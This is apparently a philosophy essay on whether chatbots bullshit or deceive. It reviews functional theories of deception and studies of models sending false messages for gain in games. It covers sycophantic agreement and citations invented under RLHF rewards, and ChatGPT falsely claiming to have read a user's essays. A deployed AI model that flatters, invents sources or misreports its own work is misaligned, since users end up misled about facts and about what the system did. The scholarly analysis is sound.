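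Stone and Stojnić (2026), in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language*, give several reasons to doubt that chatbots have such intentions, although they reject the conclusion that chatbot text is meaningless. Reinforcement learning from human feedback rewards wording, and it need not consistently favour texts that convey a particular fact. A flattering system might favour the word "yes". If a user asks whether P or Q is right and adds that she thinks it is P, the system would answer "Yes, it's P" if P is right and "Yes, it's Q" if Q is right. The rewards also reflect the pooled preferences of paid raters, whereas the guard's intention is about what one particular passenger will recognise. Stone and Stojnić do not think that web searches or step-by-step reasoning change this. These give the system more material, but the same learned preferences still guide its choice of words.

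Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, surveys other ways to reach a similar conclusion without accepting Grice's theory. One appeals to convention, which requires that those following it could do otherwise, as drivers who keep left could. A heart that pumps blood is not following a convention, and a program that can only do what its programming dictates may be more like the heart. Another comes from Bernard Williams, who tied assertion to deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs, and thought machines lacked the will to do this.

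The argument works better against bullshit than against deception. Kant's traveller packs a bag so that a thief will think he is leaving. He has no communicative intention, because his plan fails if the thief notices what he wants. So a system could lack communicative intentions and still deceive people, if it had the simpler aim of getting them to believe something false. To rule out deception, one has to deny that chatbots have even that aim. On the traditional definition, which requires an intention to cause a false belief, that denial is enough without a theory of saying. The theory matters mainly for soft bullshit, which involves no intention to mislead.

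### Fisher's mindless bullshitting

Fisher (2024), in *Large language models and their big bullshit potential*, agrees that chatbots resemble human bullshitters but thinks Frankfurt's account does not apply to them so easily. Hicks, Humphries and Slater treat indifference to truth as the mere lack of an attitude, so a mindless program has it automatically. Fisher accepts this for the sake of argument, but replies that a program must also be a speaker to bullshit. Wind in the trees that sounds like "shhh" is not telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach that happen to spell "hi" are not a greeting. Calling a system without intentions a bullshitter may be the same kind of category error. Fisher acknowledges a looser use of "say", in which a sentence says whatever its words conventionally mean, but bullshitting is an activity, so someone has to be doing it. Rival definitions of bullshit,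 such as speaking without adequate evidence, also assume a speaker.

Chatbots differ from the wind, however, because engineers designed them to produce output that takes the place of an answer in a conversation. Fisher therefore defines a counterpart of bullshitting that requires no mind. A system engages in "mindless bullshitting" when it responds to a fact-seeking prompt with something that can be true or false, without having assessed whether it is true. The historian's question about her railway station was a fact-seeking prompt, unlike a request for a fairy tale. The chatbot replied "1874" without assessing whether that was true, so its answer was mindless bullshitting even though it was correct.

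In Fisher's main example, she asked ChatGPT in October 2023 to describe the time when the former British prime minister John Major fell in a pond. It produced a story set in the summer of 1992, in which Major stepped too close to the water at a garden party or similar event and emerged soaked and smiling in front of photographers. When she entered the same prompt in November, ChatGPT replied that there was no record of such an incident and that she might be misremembering. It seemed to her as if the system had started checking its answers.

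Two replies are not enough to show this. OpenAI might have trained the model to respond more cautiously to questions with doubtful premises, or random token selection might have produced a different answer. The second reply is better whatever the cause, but by Fisher's definition it is still mindless bullshit unless something assessed it. A reader therefore cannot tell from a reply alone whether it is mindless bullshit.

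Fisher only wants to show that such a check is possible, so her case does not depend on what caused the change. A second program could compare a draft with reference texts before the user sees it, or the chatbot could pass a calculation to Wolfram Alpha or retrieve its answer from a source. The sources need not be good, because people who repeat what they learned from poor evidence are not bullshitters. A system that looked up how many rocks to eat and accurately repeated a satirical website's answer would pass her test.

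The word "assessed" causes some difficulty. When someone presses a talking clock's button to learn the time, the clock answers without assessing the sentence it produces, yet Fisher would presumably not call it a bullshitter. She also words her test as whether available information constrains the output, and the clock passes that version. But what a model learned from its training text also constrains its output, so this looser wording may excuse more chatbots than she intends.

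Fisher's definition also leaves out deception. She drops Frankfurt's claim that the bullshitter tries to hide what he is doing, and does not replace it. This has a practical advantage, because engineers can find out whether a system checks its answers without settling whether it has a mind. But the definition also covers a chatbot that begins every reply with a clear warning that nothing has checked it. In Frankfurt's bull session, this kind of openness kept the talk from being bullshit. Suppose a user believes the warning, asks when the station opened and gets an unchecked date. She has no false belief about whether the date was checked, whereas the historian wrongly believed that something had checked hers. The definition counts both cases as mindless bullshitting. It therefore identifies a process that may mislead people about its purpose, but does not distinguish the cases in which it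 has misled someone.

Fisher leaves open how much this matters. If the danger of bullshit lies entirely in content that someone or something produces without regard for truth, the definition captures what we should worry about. But the danger might lie partly in the bullshitter's mind and character, which a mindless system lacks.

### A bullshitter with nothing to gain

The political theorist Andrew Routledge thinks that more is missing than a speaker. In Routledge (2025), in *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article for Times Higher Education, he argues that Frankfurt was making a moral point about institutions that depend on respect for truth. A bullshitter threatens that respect because he pursues an ulterior motive without caring whether what he says is true. "Remove that motive and the concept collapses", he writes. A person who is rehearsing a script or singing lyrics is also indifferent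 to whether the words are true, but is hardly bullshitting. Routledge says that chatbots have no motives that threaten truth either. Their owners may bias them, but bias need not involve indifference to truth. (He also denies that they are indifferent, comparing them to a compass that helps us find north indirectly.)

If he is right, Fisher has kept the word "bullshitting" but removed what gave it its point. His article *Has the world gone botshit crazy?* (2025) counts her among the critics who do not fully answer Hicks, Humphries and Slater on their own terms.

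The rehearsal example does not isolate the role of motive. An actor may have plenty of motives, including money and fame, and his rehearsal is still not bullshit, because everyone present knows what he is doing. Suppose he is practising the part of a doctor in a railway carriage, and a passenger who takes him for a real doctor writes down his advice. He is not trying to influence her and does not know that she is listening, so it would be unfair to call him a bullshitter. Routledge's view is right about the actor. But the passenger now has baseless medical advice that she believes came from a doctor, and the actor's lack of a motive does not correct her mistake. A chatbot user who mistakes the purpose of an answer is in a similar position.

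### Chatbots as characters

Mallory uses make-believe to explain why people ask chatbots questions and act on the answers if chatbots say nothing. He borrows from the philosopher Kendall Walton the idea of a prop, an object whose features determine what the players of a game are to imagine. A doll prompts a child to imagine that the doll is a baby, and the text on the screen prompts the user to imagine that a character is speaking to her. Mallory says the text is literally meaningless but "fictionally meaningful". A prop does not need a maker with intentions. In one of Walton's examples, cracks in a rock happen to spell out a story about three bears, and people could read and enjoy it although nobody wrote it.

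Mallory's main example is ELIZA, the 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist. Its creator, Joseph Weizenbaum, reported that his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, started typing to it and soon asked him to leave the room. Weizenbaum saw such reactions as a kind of delusional thinking, but Mallory doubts this. He argues that if the secretary had really believed the program was an intelligent being, she might have worried about switching the computer off at night. He thinks it more likely that she was typing about personal matters and wanted privacy, and that she was no more deluded than someone who cries when a character dies on stage. He concedes that, unlike Weizenbaum, he was not there.

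Make-believe can also teach people about the real world. Italy is not a boot, but someone who hears that Crotone is on the arch of the boot learns roughly where to find it. Mallory thinks we use pocket calculators in a similar way, pretending that they answer our questions. We can trust those answers because the figures on the display reliably match the correct results.

If Mallory is right, a chatbot that seems to pose as a person does not fool most users, because they are only pretending that somebody is there. But they can still be wrong about how the text relates to the facts. When the historian copies "1874" into her notes, she stops pretending and treats the date as a fact about the station. Treating a calculator's display as fact is justified because it matches the arithmetic, but she is assuming that something has checked the chatbot's date against a record, and nothing has.

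Mallory argues that make-believe best explains how people treat chatbots. Either people believe they are dealing with agents, which would be delusion on an enormous scale, or they are pretending, and he finds pretence more plausible. He admits exceptions, such as someone who argues with a social media bot, believing it is a person. But some people may read chatbots as they read a departure board at a station, without either believing or pretending that it is a person. The exceptions may also be serious. Friend and Goffin, in *Chatbot-fictionalism and empathetic AI*, discuss chatbots that detect and imitate emotion, which critics fear will leave people who treat them as real persons open to dependency and exploitation.

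### The airport loudspeaker

Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller ask why an announcement over an airport loudspeaker should be an assertion when an employee makes it but not when a computer does. In both cases the message has the same function, and passengers have the same experience of hearing it and learn from it in the same way. Almotahari (2025), in *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI*, quotes this argument and develops it into a reply to anyone who says that chatbots cannot assert. We can accept that assertion requires beliefs, decisions and intentions, which programs lack, and call their output "quasi-assertion" instead. But it may be enough for passing on knowledge that stored information reliably causes the sentence. If so, denying that chatbots assert settles only what to call their output.

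The same reasoning applies to errors. If the computer announces gate 12 for a flight that leaves from gate 21, passengers go to the wrong gate with the same false belief a mistaken employee would have given them.

Almotahari rejects the reply because he thinks people ordinarily pass on knowledge by cooperating. A cooperative speaker has what he calls discursive respect, a disposition to take proper account of what the other person wants from the conversation and to act accordingly. When one partner in a joint activity shows this respect, the other owes it in return. Someone who walks away from a friend in mid-sentence owes her an explanation, but a user who closes the browser tab while a chatbot is still replying owes it nothing. Almotahari infers that the chatbot has no discursive respect for its user, since otherwise the user would owe it some. He concludes that it cannot assert anything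 and that renaming its output "quasi-assertion" does not help. He adds that even calling it a bullshitter "may in fact be overly charitable", because a bullshitter at least understands how truth ought to govern assertion.

The argument's weak step is to infer what chatbots are like from what we owe them. Almotahari suggests that we owe discursive respect only to beings that disrespect could harm. But a helper who could not be hurt or offended might still pay close attention to what we want to know. We could walk away without wronging this helper, who would still have been cooperating with us. Almotahari could answer that such attention is not respect in his sense. But then vulnerability is part of what he means by "respect", and the fact that we can leave a chat without wronging the chatbot is little evidence of how it deals with our questions.

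Even if Almotahari's argument succeeds, it does not show that chatbots cannot mislead. He accepts that people can learn from things that make no assertions, such as reliable clocks and animal signals. People can also form false beliefs from such things.

### Words that nobody meant

Stone and Stojnić challenge the idea that words have no meaning without a communicative intention behind them. In one of their examples, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text he wrote for his child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." He did not intend to tell the nurse anything about a patient. But if the nurse carries out a test at four, she can fairly say that she was following his instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning. In another example, a speaker means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "rats". The sentence is about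 rats and is false, and the speaker would lose the point in a trivia contest.

On Stone and Stojnić's account, words get their meaning from conventions and from how a speaker came to produce them. People select words from a mental store they built by learning from earlier speakers. A language model acquires something comparable in training, and Stone and Stojnić point to evidence that models distinguish senses of the same word, such as "racket" meaning a noise and "racket" meaning tennis equipment. The wind has no such store, so a sound like "Spain" in a gust of wind is not a word. They compare a chatbot with a chess program, which makes real chess moves although it does not intend to follow the rules.

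A defender of the intention requirement could reply that the doctor and the speaker who said "rats" were both trying to communicate something, and that slips have meaning only because most speech goes as intended. But a chatbot's words also depend on language that was used as intended, in the human writing it was trained on. The examples do show that a sentence can have a meaning that nobody intended on that occasion.

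If Stone and Stojnić are right, the sentence about the railway station is an ordinary true sentence of English, and the historian can read it as one without pretending anything. They stress that this is a low bar, and they leave open whether the chatbot itself asserts anything. Someone who accepts their account can therefore still hold that a chatbot is not a speaker, but not that its text is meaningless.

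They also think we need meaning in order to criticise chatbots. In June 2025 the writer Amanda Guinzburg published a conversation in which she had asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. When she asked whether it was really reading them, it replied that it was reading every word and quoted lines that were not in the essay. It had not retrieved the essays. Anyone who believed the reply was therefore wrong about both the content and what the system was doing. The reply could have this effect whether or not ChatGPT counts as a speaker.

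### What language models know about asserting

We would expect a speaker to have some grasp of what an assertion requires. In *Assertion and Belief*, Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested language models with Moore's paradox, the oddity of sentences such as "The side gate is closed, but I don't believe that." They tested 11 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. They built such sentences from 200 simple statements and asked whether it made sense for a person called Robin to say them sincerely. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones ending in "but that's okay" and more often than outright contradictions. People rank the three kinds in the same order.

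In a changed version of the situation, a teacher asks Robin to read aloud the sentence on her worksheet, "The side gate is closed", and to add a comment. Her words now make sense because she is not vouching for the sentence she reads. The models' acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points when they reasoned before answering and 40 when they did not. For the ordinary sentence, the same classroom setting raised acceptance by only 6 and 15 points, respectively. This suggests that the models were responding to the difference between asserting and reading aloud, not just to a familiar string of words.

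A further test checked whether the models reached these judgements by reasoning about the speaker. Each model rated how likely Robin was to say various things in 12 situations. It also rated, separately, how likely she was to be in each situation, given what she had said. The two sets of ratings should agree if the second came from reasoning about the speaker, but often they did not. In one situation, Robin has evidence that something is true but believes that it is false. Many models ruled out the paradoxical sentence there when predicting what she would say, but treated the same situation as a possible source when explaining why someone had said it. Such mismatches became more common when the models reasoned first. In the earlier tests, models such as Haiku and the Qwen family mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their written reasoning.

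Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to recognize that such sentences are odd without reasoning from what assertion requires of a speaker. They caution that larger commercial models may differ and that a model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its answer.

These results weakly support the view that chatbots are not speakers. The models were judging Robin's assertions, and the researchers did not test whether the models' own answers to users are assertions. Many fluent human speakers might also give inconsistent ratings on such a task. Most of the models expected Robin to assert only what she believed, which counts slightly against Almotahari's suggestion that language models do not understand how assertion works.

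### Misled by nobody

Suppose that chatbots are not speakers and have no aims. The historian would still wrongly believe, because of the chatbot's reply, that someone or something had checked her date, but no agent would have misled her. She would be like a traveller who misses his train because the station clock has stopped. The clock misled him, but on the traditional definition it did not deceive him, and calling it dishonest would make no sense.

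The conclusion that a chatbot cannot deceive depends on a definition of deception that requires intention. Biologists call some animal signals deceptive because the signals benefit the sender, without assuming that the animal intends anything. In that functional sense, a chatbot might deceive without being a speaker. And even if a chatbot is not a speaker, the people who make or run it can still be responsible for misleading users, just as a railway company is to blame if it knows that a station clock has stopped and leaves it on the wall.

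## The case that deception needs no intention

A dronefly has no sting, but its stripes resemble a honeybee's, and predators that avoid bees tend to leave it alone. The fly doesn't know what it looks like, but biologists still count this as deception because of how the resemblance evolved. Over many generations, flies that looked more like bees were more likely to survive because other animals mistook them for bees. If training can shape a chatbot's answers as predators shaped the fly's stripes, a chatbot could deceive people even if it has no intentions and never really asserts anything.

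### Ruling out accidents

Without the intention, the traditional definition of deception is just "causing a false belief", and by that standard a stopped clock deceives everyone who reads it. The intention was there to rule out accidents, so a definition without minds needs another way to do so. The philosopher Brian Skyrms, in a 2010 book on signalling, used benefit to the sender. Fallis and Lewis, in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, defend a version of his view with three conditions:

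- The sender sends the receiver a signal.
- The signal misleads the receiver.
- The sender benefits from misleading the receiver.

A signal need not be deliberate. A peacock's tail counts as a signal, and Skyrms wanted his theory to apply even to bacteria. A signal can also mislead without causing a false belief. A big bet at poker may not convince an opponent that the bettor has a strong hand, but it can make him doubtful enough to fold. The condition that the sender benefits replaces intention. If misleading others benefits the sender, natural selection or a similar process will keep the signal in use, so it is no accident that receivers are misled. Skyrms also wrote that deception harms the receiver. Fallis and Lewis drop this condition because a white lie may benefit the person who believes it, and because the receiver's loss does not help explain why anyone sends the signal.

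Fallis and Lewis also correct Skyrms's definition of "misleads", which counted a signal as misleading if it raised the probability of anything false. Suppose a street performer hides a ball under one of three cups, and a player lifts the third cup and finds nothing. The probabilities for the three cups change from 1/3 each to 1/2, 1/2 and 0. One of the two remaining cups is empty, but the probability that the ball is under it has gone up, so by Skyrms's definition the player was misled by what he saw. Fallis and Lewis instead count a signal as misleading if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate.

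Whether a misleading signal benefits the sender depends on what the sender's payoff is compared with. In one of Fallis and Lewis's games, a sender earns 4 points from a misleading signal and would have earned nothing if the receiver had known the truth. Skyrms would call that a benefit. But a signal that gives the receiver no information earns 12, and the sender's average in that situation is 4.5. In the learning process that Skyrms usually assumes, a signal becomes more common only if it earns more than the average, so the misleading signal would gradually disappear. Fallis and Lewis conclude that its appearance could be an accident, even though it benefits the sender in Skyrms's sense.

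We can picture this learning process as an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each signal. The sender draws a ball, sends the matching signal, and then adds or removes balls of that colour according to the payoff. Common forms of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) work in much the same way. They score several answers to the same question and make those with above-average scores more likely. Training therefore reinforces a misleading answer only if it scores above the average for its group, which may include an honest "I don't know".

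### Function instead of benefit

Some definitions of deception require the deceiver to benefit, but a language model may not be the kind of thing that can benefit from anything. Artiga and Paternotte (2017) avoid this problem in *Deception*, which is mainly about animals. They define something as deceptive if it has the function of causing misinformation and actually causes it. They reject the benefit requirement because people sometimes tell lies that leave them worse off and help or hurt others. They found no real examples in other species and had to invent some, so their argument against the requirement rests mostly on human lies.

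Artiga and Paternotte define a thing's function as the effect that explains why the thing exists, as pumping blood explains why animals have hearts. A lie gets its function from the liar's intention, while a dronefly's stripes get theirs from natural selection. A capuchin monkey that gives an alarm call because it wrongly thinks it has seen a predator misinforms its companions but doesn't deceive them, because alarm calls exist to warn of real predators. Artiga and Paternotte do not discuss the training of language models, but training strengthens some tendencies and weakens others because of their effects, and several philosophical theories of function allow learning to confer functions as evolution does. Hicks, Humphries and Slater also appealed to training when they argued that ChatGPT has something like an intention to pose as a person, but the functional definition of deception does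 not require such an intention.

The two accounts disagree about a famous case, in which female *Photuris* fireflies copy the mating flashes of *Photinus* females and eat the *Photinus* males that respond. Fallis and Lewis accept the awkward consequence that this is no longer deception once the males' responses have adapted to the number of predators. The flash then correctly indicates that some female is nearby, and it doesn't change the odds that she is a mate rather than a predator. Artiga and Paternotte still count it as deception, since the flash exists because males mistake the predator for a mate.

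The same disagreement would arise over a reader who already allows for how often chatbots invent references. On Fallis and Lewis's account, another invented reference need not mislead her. On Artiga and Paternotte's, the reference may still have the function of misleading her, and it deceives her if she takes it to be real.

### A test for language models

Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, based an experiment on a definition of deception from research on animals. Under that definition, deception occurs when a receiver registers a sender's signal, the sender benefits if the receiver acts as though the signal had its usual meaning, and that meaning is untrue. Taylor and Bergen count anything that helps a language model carry out the instructions in its prompt as a benefit to the model. They also require the output to contradict something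 available to the model from its training data or the prompt, and they distinguish deception from hallucination.

The researchers tested 18 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on simple two-player games. In the main version, each model chose option A or B and wrote a message to the other player, who then chose. The players' interests conflicted, so a model could gain if the other player believed a false message. For example, it might choose A and then write that it had chosen B. The instructions did not mention deception. They ran each condition 144 times per model and counted how often the message contradicted the choice.

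A contradiction might have come from confusion, so Taylor and Bergen compared this game with others in which a false message would gain less or nothing. In one, every outcome was worth zero points. In another, the other player had already chosen before the model wrote its message. Confusion should produce contradictions equally often in all of these games. But 11 of the 18 models contradicted themselves significantly more often in the competitive game than in the zero-point game, and 11 did so more often when the message could still affect the other player's choice. Only four models showed a significant difference when the comparison was with a cooperative game, in which both players could get their best outcome together. Taylor and Bergen report that the effect of changing the payoffs remained significant in four models after correction for the number of comparisons.

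Reminding the models that lying is morally wrong significantly reduced the contradictions in eight of them. Models that did better on separate reasoning tests tended to adjust their messages more to the incentives, although this is only a correlation. The results also depended on details of the prompt. When the researchers told Llama 3 70B more explicitly what the other player knew, its rate of contradiction in the competitive game fell significantly.

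The experiment shows how to look for deception without asking what a model intends. Its main evidence is that false messages became more common when the sender could gain from them in the game. But it did not test every part of the definition. Taylor and Bergen assumed a trusting receiver and did not measure whether the messages fooled anyone. They also did not examine whether training had favoured false messages because they mislead. They acknowledge that the models may have been reproducing strategies or playing a deceptive role found in their training text.

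Researchers who study robots define deception in ways that can include indifference to truth. *Robot Betrayal*, by Danaher, describes Alistair Isaac and Will Bridewell's account, in which a speaker deceives by violating the normal expectations of a conversation to serve some ulterior end. Their account explicitly includes bullshitting, meaning reckless disregard for the truth. Danaher extends it from speech to appearance and behaviour, and says that the ulterior end may belong to the robot or to a third party, such as its manufacturer. A system that makes up an answer to a question it has no information about cannot meet Taylor and Bergen's requirement that it contradict information available to it. It can still meet Danaher's conditions if people expect a checked answer and the made-up answer serves somebody's purpose.

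### A slip, an invented citation and a flattering "yes"

Suppose a chatbot tells the historian that her railway station opened in 1881, when it really opened in 1874. The software picked an unlikely token, and nothing in training had favoured the wrong year over the right one. The answer gave her a false belief, but that was not its function. The error was an accident, like the mistaken monkey's alarm call.

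Now suppose the historian asks for a source and the chatbot confidently cites an article that does not exist. During its training, raters compared similar answers with more candid ones that offered no source. They preferred the answers with citations because they believed, without checking, that the articles were real, and RLHF then made such answers more common. The tendency to invent citations therefore grew because it misled people. If the historian also believes the citation, the answer meets both of Artiga and Paternotte's conditions. It also meets Fallis and Lewis's if a higher score counts as a benefit to the model.

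Whether an invented citation is deceptive depends largely on which habit the training strengthened. If nearly all the citations that raters rewarded were real, the model's habit of citing articles exists because it points people to sources, and an invented citation is a failure of that habit. The case for deception is stronger if training rewarded a narrower habit of producing a citation when the model has no source to cite, since it is hard to see why raters would reward that if they knew the citations were invented. Invented citations alone do not settle which habit was strengthened, because a model that has only learned to continue text can also produce them. A plausible entry is a likely continuation of a bibliography, and that earlier stage of training rewards resemblance to existing text whether or not anyone believes the result. A better test would be whether raters stop preferring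 such answers when they can check each article.

Flattery is harder to classify. Suppose the historian says that she thinks the station opened in 1881, and the chatbot agrees. It misleads her by making her more confident in a false belief she already held. How to classify this depends on why raters rewarded agreement. A rater who also believed the 1881 date may have preferred the answer because it matched his opinion, in which case it was rewarded for fitting an existing mistake rather than producing one. Or he may have enjoyed the agreement, in which case the function of agreeing is to please him, and his mistake is a side effect.

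But agreement often pleases people because they take it as a sign that they are right. If the rater had known that the chatbot would have agreed just as readily with 1874 or 1890, he might have valued its "yes" very little. If so, the chatbot was rewarded because its agreement misled him about what the answer depended on. So a habit of agreeing can have the function of misleading people about the purpose of an answer, even if it does not have the function of misleading them about railway stations. This does not apply to everyone, since some people enjoy flattery they can see through.

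| Case | Does it mislead the reader? | Did training favour it because it misleads? | Did the model have the truth available? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong date, picked by chance | Yes | No | Perhaps |
| Invented citation | Yes | Yes, if raters rewarded it because they thought it real | Usually not |
| Agreement with a mistake | Yes, by making her surer | Yes, if raters took it for independent confirmation | Often |

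The last column shows where Taylor and Bergen's test would give a different result. A chatbot that agrees that the year was 1881 may well give the right year when asked neutrally, so it can contradict information it has. But a chatbot that invents an article usually has no real article to conceal, so their test would miss many invented citations that the functional definition may count as deceptive.

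Indifference to truth is still not sufficient for deception. An indifferent system may mislead people whenever it happens to be wrong, but its indifference gives no reason to expect misleading answers to become more common than accurate ones. Rewarding false impressions does give a reason to expect this, whether or not the system cares about anything. Finding out how much RLHF has increased false claims requires measurement.

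### An expert manner as mimicry

The original answer the historian received, 1874, was correct, so if it misled her, it misled her about whether anything had checked the date. One version of the theory in Artiga and Paternotte's *Deception as Mimicry* (2023) fits this kind of mistake. They propose that a deceptive trait is a partial copy of something else, and that its function is to put the receiver in the same state of mind as the original would, except that the resulting belief is false. Stick insects copy twigs, and a liar's sentence copies one that an honest speaker would use, even if nobody has said that sentence before.

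In the chatbot's case, the original would be an answer from a knowledgeable person who had looked the matter up. Such a person tends to write in complete sentences and give exact dates without hesitating. A chatbot's answer can read the same way when no one has looked anything up, and a reader may believe it was produced the same way. If raters preferred this manner because it made them think the answers had been checked, then the manner has the function of misleading people about purpose, whether or not the date is correct.

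There are more innocent explanations of the expert manner. Models may write this way because they learned from encyclopedias and textbooks, and raters may have liked the result because it was clear and quick to read. For Artiga and Paternotte, a resemblance is deceptive only if it exists because of the mistake it produces. Researchers could test for this by telling some raters how the system arrived at each answer and telling others nothing. If the informed raters largely lost their preference for the expert manner, that would be good evidence that it had succeeded by suggesting a check that never happened. If they still preferred it, its clarity would be the better explanation.

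The manner also need not mislead every time. Monarch and viceroy butterflies look alike and both taste unpleasant, so a predator that avoids one because it resembles the other does not miss a palatable meal. Artiga and Paternotte do not usually count such resemblances as deceptive. If a chatbot has searched the railway's archive, its reader would be right to think that the confident answer had some backing, even though a chatbot that had searched nothing might use the same sentence.

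Danaher's classification of robot deception helps to separate the mistakes that a reader might make. He divides it into three kinds:

- **External state deception** concerns the world outside the robot. A medical robot that misrepresents a patient's health to sell treatment is an example.
- **Superficial state deception** suggests that the robot has a capacity or inner state that it lacks, such as affection.
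- **Hidden state deception** conceals a capacity or state that the robot does have. A robot might turn its eyes away from someone while recording her with a hidden camera.

He had physical robots in mind, but the division also applies to chatbots. An invented citation misrepresents the world. An expert manner may suggest checking that did not take place, which would be superficial state deception. A friendly "yes" may hide a strong tendency to agree with whatever the user thinks. Misleading someone about purpose can therefore mean pretending to care about the truth or concealing some other tendency. Frankfurt's orator does both, since he feigns a concern with history and hides his wish to look patriotic.

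Danaher doubts that superficial state deception is usually deception at all. He argues that we judge other people's feelings by their behaviour, since we cannot observe the feelings directly, and that we should judge robots the same way. If a robot behaves affectionately in every respect, we have good reason to treat its affection as genuine. But he accepts that a signal can be deceptive if it conflicts with the robot's other behaviour. This defence may work for a companion chatbot that seems to like its user, but it is much weaker for one that seems to have checked a date, because there is a record of whether it ran a search. For example, ChatGPT's assurance to Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading her essays conflicted with the lines it made up.

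### Deception without a wrongdoer

A defender of the traditional definition can object that the functional view makes deception too common and too innocent. On that view, orchids that attract male bees by resembling female ones are deceivers, yet nobody blames an orchid. People who call a chatbot deceptive usually mean to accuse it of something. If it deceives only as an orchid does, calling it deceptive still sounds like an accusation, even though nobody deserves the blame.

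The objection is partly mistaken, because the traditional definition does not require the deceiver's intention to be morally wrong. Danaher gives the example of someone who lies to the Nazi authorities to protect Jews hidden in the basement. Most people would call that person a hero. Both definitions therefore leave open whether deception is wrong. Sharkey and Sharkey (2021) argue in *We need to talk about deception in social robotics!* that robots can deceive people whether or not anyone intends it, and that this is wrong when it harms individuals or society. Their focus on how deception affects people explains why a false belief about a robot's abilities can matter even if nobody planned it. The condition about selection distinguishes a deceptive robot from a stopped clock, which this focus does not do by itself.

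That distinction matters in practice because more information about railway stations should make a chatbot's accidental errors about them rarer, but it may not remove a habit of creating false impressions that training continues to reward. If raters begin to check whether cited articles exist, training may lead the model to cite real articles that do not support its claims instead of inventing articles. Calling the habit deceptive can help an engineer anticipate this change, even if she thinks that the model has no mind.

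But the objection is right that we usually look at intention to decide whom to hold responsible. When a hunter floats a wooden duck on a pond to attract real ones, the decoy has the function of misleading, and we readily say that the hunter deceived the ducks. When an AI system is trained into a habit of inventing citations, there may be nobody who intended to mislead. The engineers wanted useful answers, the raters tried to pick them, and the habit could have spread simply because nobody looked up the cited articles.

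## The case that makers and users are the deceivers

The people who build, sell and use chatbots have intentions, whether or not chatbots do. Hicks, Humphries and Slater rely on this in their 2024 paper when they argue that someone tries to deceive the reader about the nature of the enterprise "somewhere along the line", and that this justifies calling the output hard bullshit even if the program has no intentions of its own. On this view, the deception about purpose is real, and the people responsible could include the company that designs a text generator and advertises it as a source of answers, the person who passes off its text as considered work, and the public, whose own bullshit the model was trained on.

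### What the designers wanted

The biologists Carl Bergstrom and C. Brandon Ogbunu made an early case against the designers in an Undark opinion piece, *ChatGPT Isn't 'Hallucinating.' It's Bullshitting* (2023). They accept that bullshitting involves a deliberate effort to persuade, and that a program may not be capable of one, but they argue that the person with the intent need not be the AI. They propose that an algorithm bullshits when its creators design it to impress or persuade people "without taking care to maximize the truth or logical consistency" of its output. When ChatGPT's output stated that 2.5 billion people live on Mars, it was working as designed, because its makers built it to guess when its training data ran out. A post on the linguistics blog Language Log, which shares the title *ChatGPT is bullshit* (2024) with the Glasgow philosophers' paper, calls this sort of view "Frankfurtian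 bullshit by proxy".

One advantage of the account is that we know how to investigate it. Companies' instructions for raters, accuracy tests and emails are evidence of what their staff wanted and how much care they took. But "maximize" is too strict a standard. The publisher of a pocket encyclopedia could always pay for another fact-checker, and we don't call him a bullshitter for hiring only two. If the standard is reasonable care instead, the verdict depends on what accuracy was achievable at the time and at what cost, so it could differ between a chatbot and its successor.

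Wanting to impress people is also different from wanting to mislead them. A company might want its chatbot to impress people with good prose. The account supports a charge of deception only if the company also wanted users to take the text for something it was not. Bergstrom and Ogbunu describe a gulf between what AI systems do and what the average user thinks they do, but they say many modern technologies have the same problem. Most drivers misunderstand their brakes, but the manufacturer has deceived them only if it encouraged the misunderstanding or chose to profit from it.

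A general intention to deceive is enough, so the designers could have deceived the historian without being close to her conversation or having any view about her railway station. A man who sells thermometers with the reading painted on deceives every buyer about the instrument, although he has no opinion about the temperature in their kitchens. In the same way, a company could deceive the historian about what kind of thing was answering her without intending her to believe anything about 1874. Companies are therefore much better candidates for misleading people about purpose than about content.

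Another reason to look at people is the worry that the word "hallucination" shifts blame onto the software. In Scientific American, Hicks, Humphries and Slater add that we will need to know who is responsible as the technology moves into areas such as health care. The worry seems to apply to "bullshitter" too, since a headline like "ChatGPT bullshitted a lawyer" would also blame the software. They also use "bullshit machine", which is better in this respect because machines have makers and operators.

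### The student's essay and the manager's report

The 2024 paper argues that even if ChatGPT is not itself a hard bullshitter, the person using it may be one, if she does not care whether its text is true and wants her readers to believe it. Its example is a student who hands in an essay that ChatGPT wrote. The paper reasons that if she had cared about accuracy, she would not have used a program notorious for inventing sources. She does care about something, though, because if she asked for an essay on the philosophy of science and received a recipe for Bakewell tarts, she would not submit it.

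Hicks, Humphries and Slater are not quite satisfied with this. They compare the essay with one whose author has filled it with fancy words from a thesaurus. We might call that essay bullshit, but we would not blame the thesaurus. ChatGPT seems to contribute more than a thesaurus, because it composes the sentences, but less than a human bullshitter, who can start unprompted. They also cite Frankfurt's remark that bullshit remains bullshit when somebody repeats it, if its originator was unconcerned with truth. As they recognize, this leaves open who the originator is. If it is the program, we return to the dispute about its mind, and if it is the student, she has originated sentences that she may not even have read.

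The charge that she deceives her marker is much simpler. She intentionally gives him the false belief that the essay shows her own understanding, which is deception on the traditional definition. This has little to do with indifference to truth. Another student might check every sentence in the library, correct two mistakes and then submit the essay as her own work. She cares about the truth but deceives the marker just as much. A third might skip the checking but write at the top that a chatbot produced the essay, which would be lazy but would deceive nobody.

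Markers can't reliably tell from a text whether AI wrote it. Routledge cites a study in which University of Reading researchers submitted AI-generated coursework across a range of modules. Markers failed to detect 94 per cent of it, and it earned grades roughly half a classification above the average student's. He also cites a 2025 survey in which 88 per cent of undergraduates had used generative AI for an assessment, up from 53 per cent a year earlier. The survey figure doesn't measure cheating, because it can include uses that a university allows.

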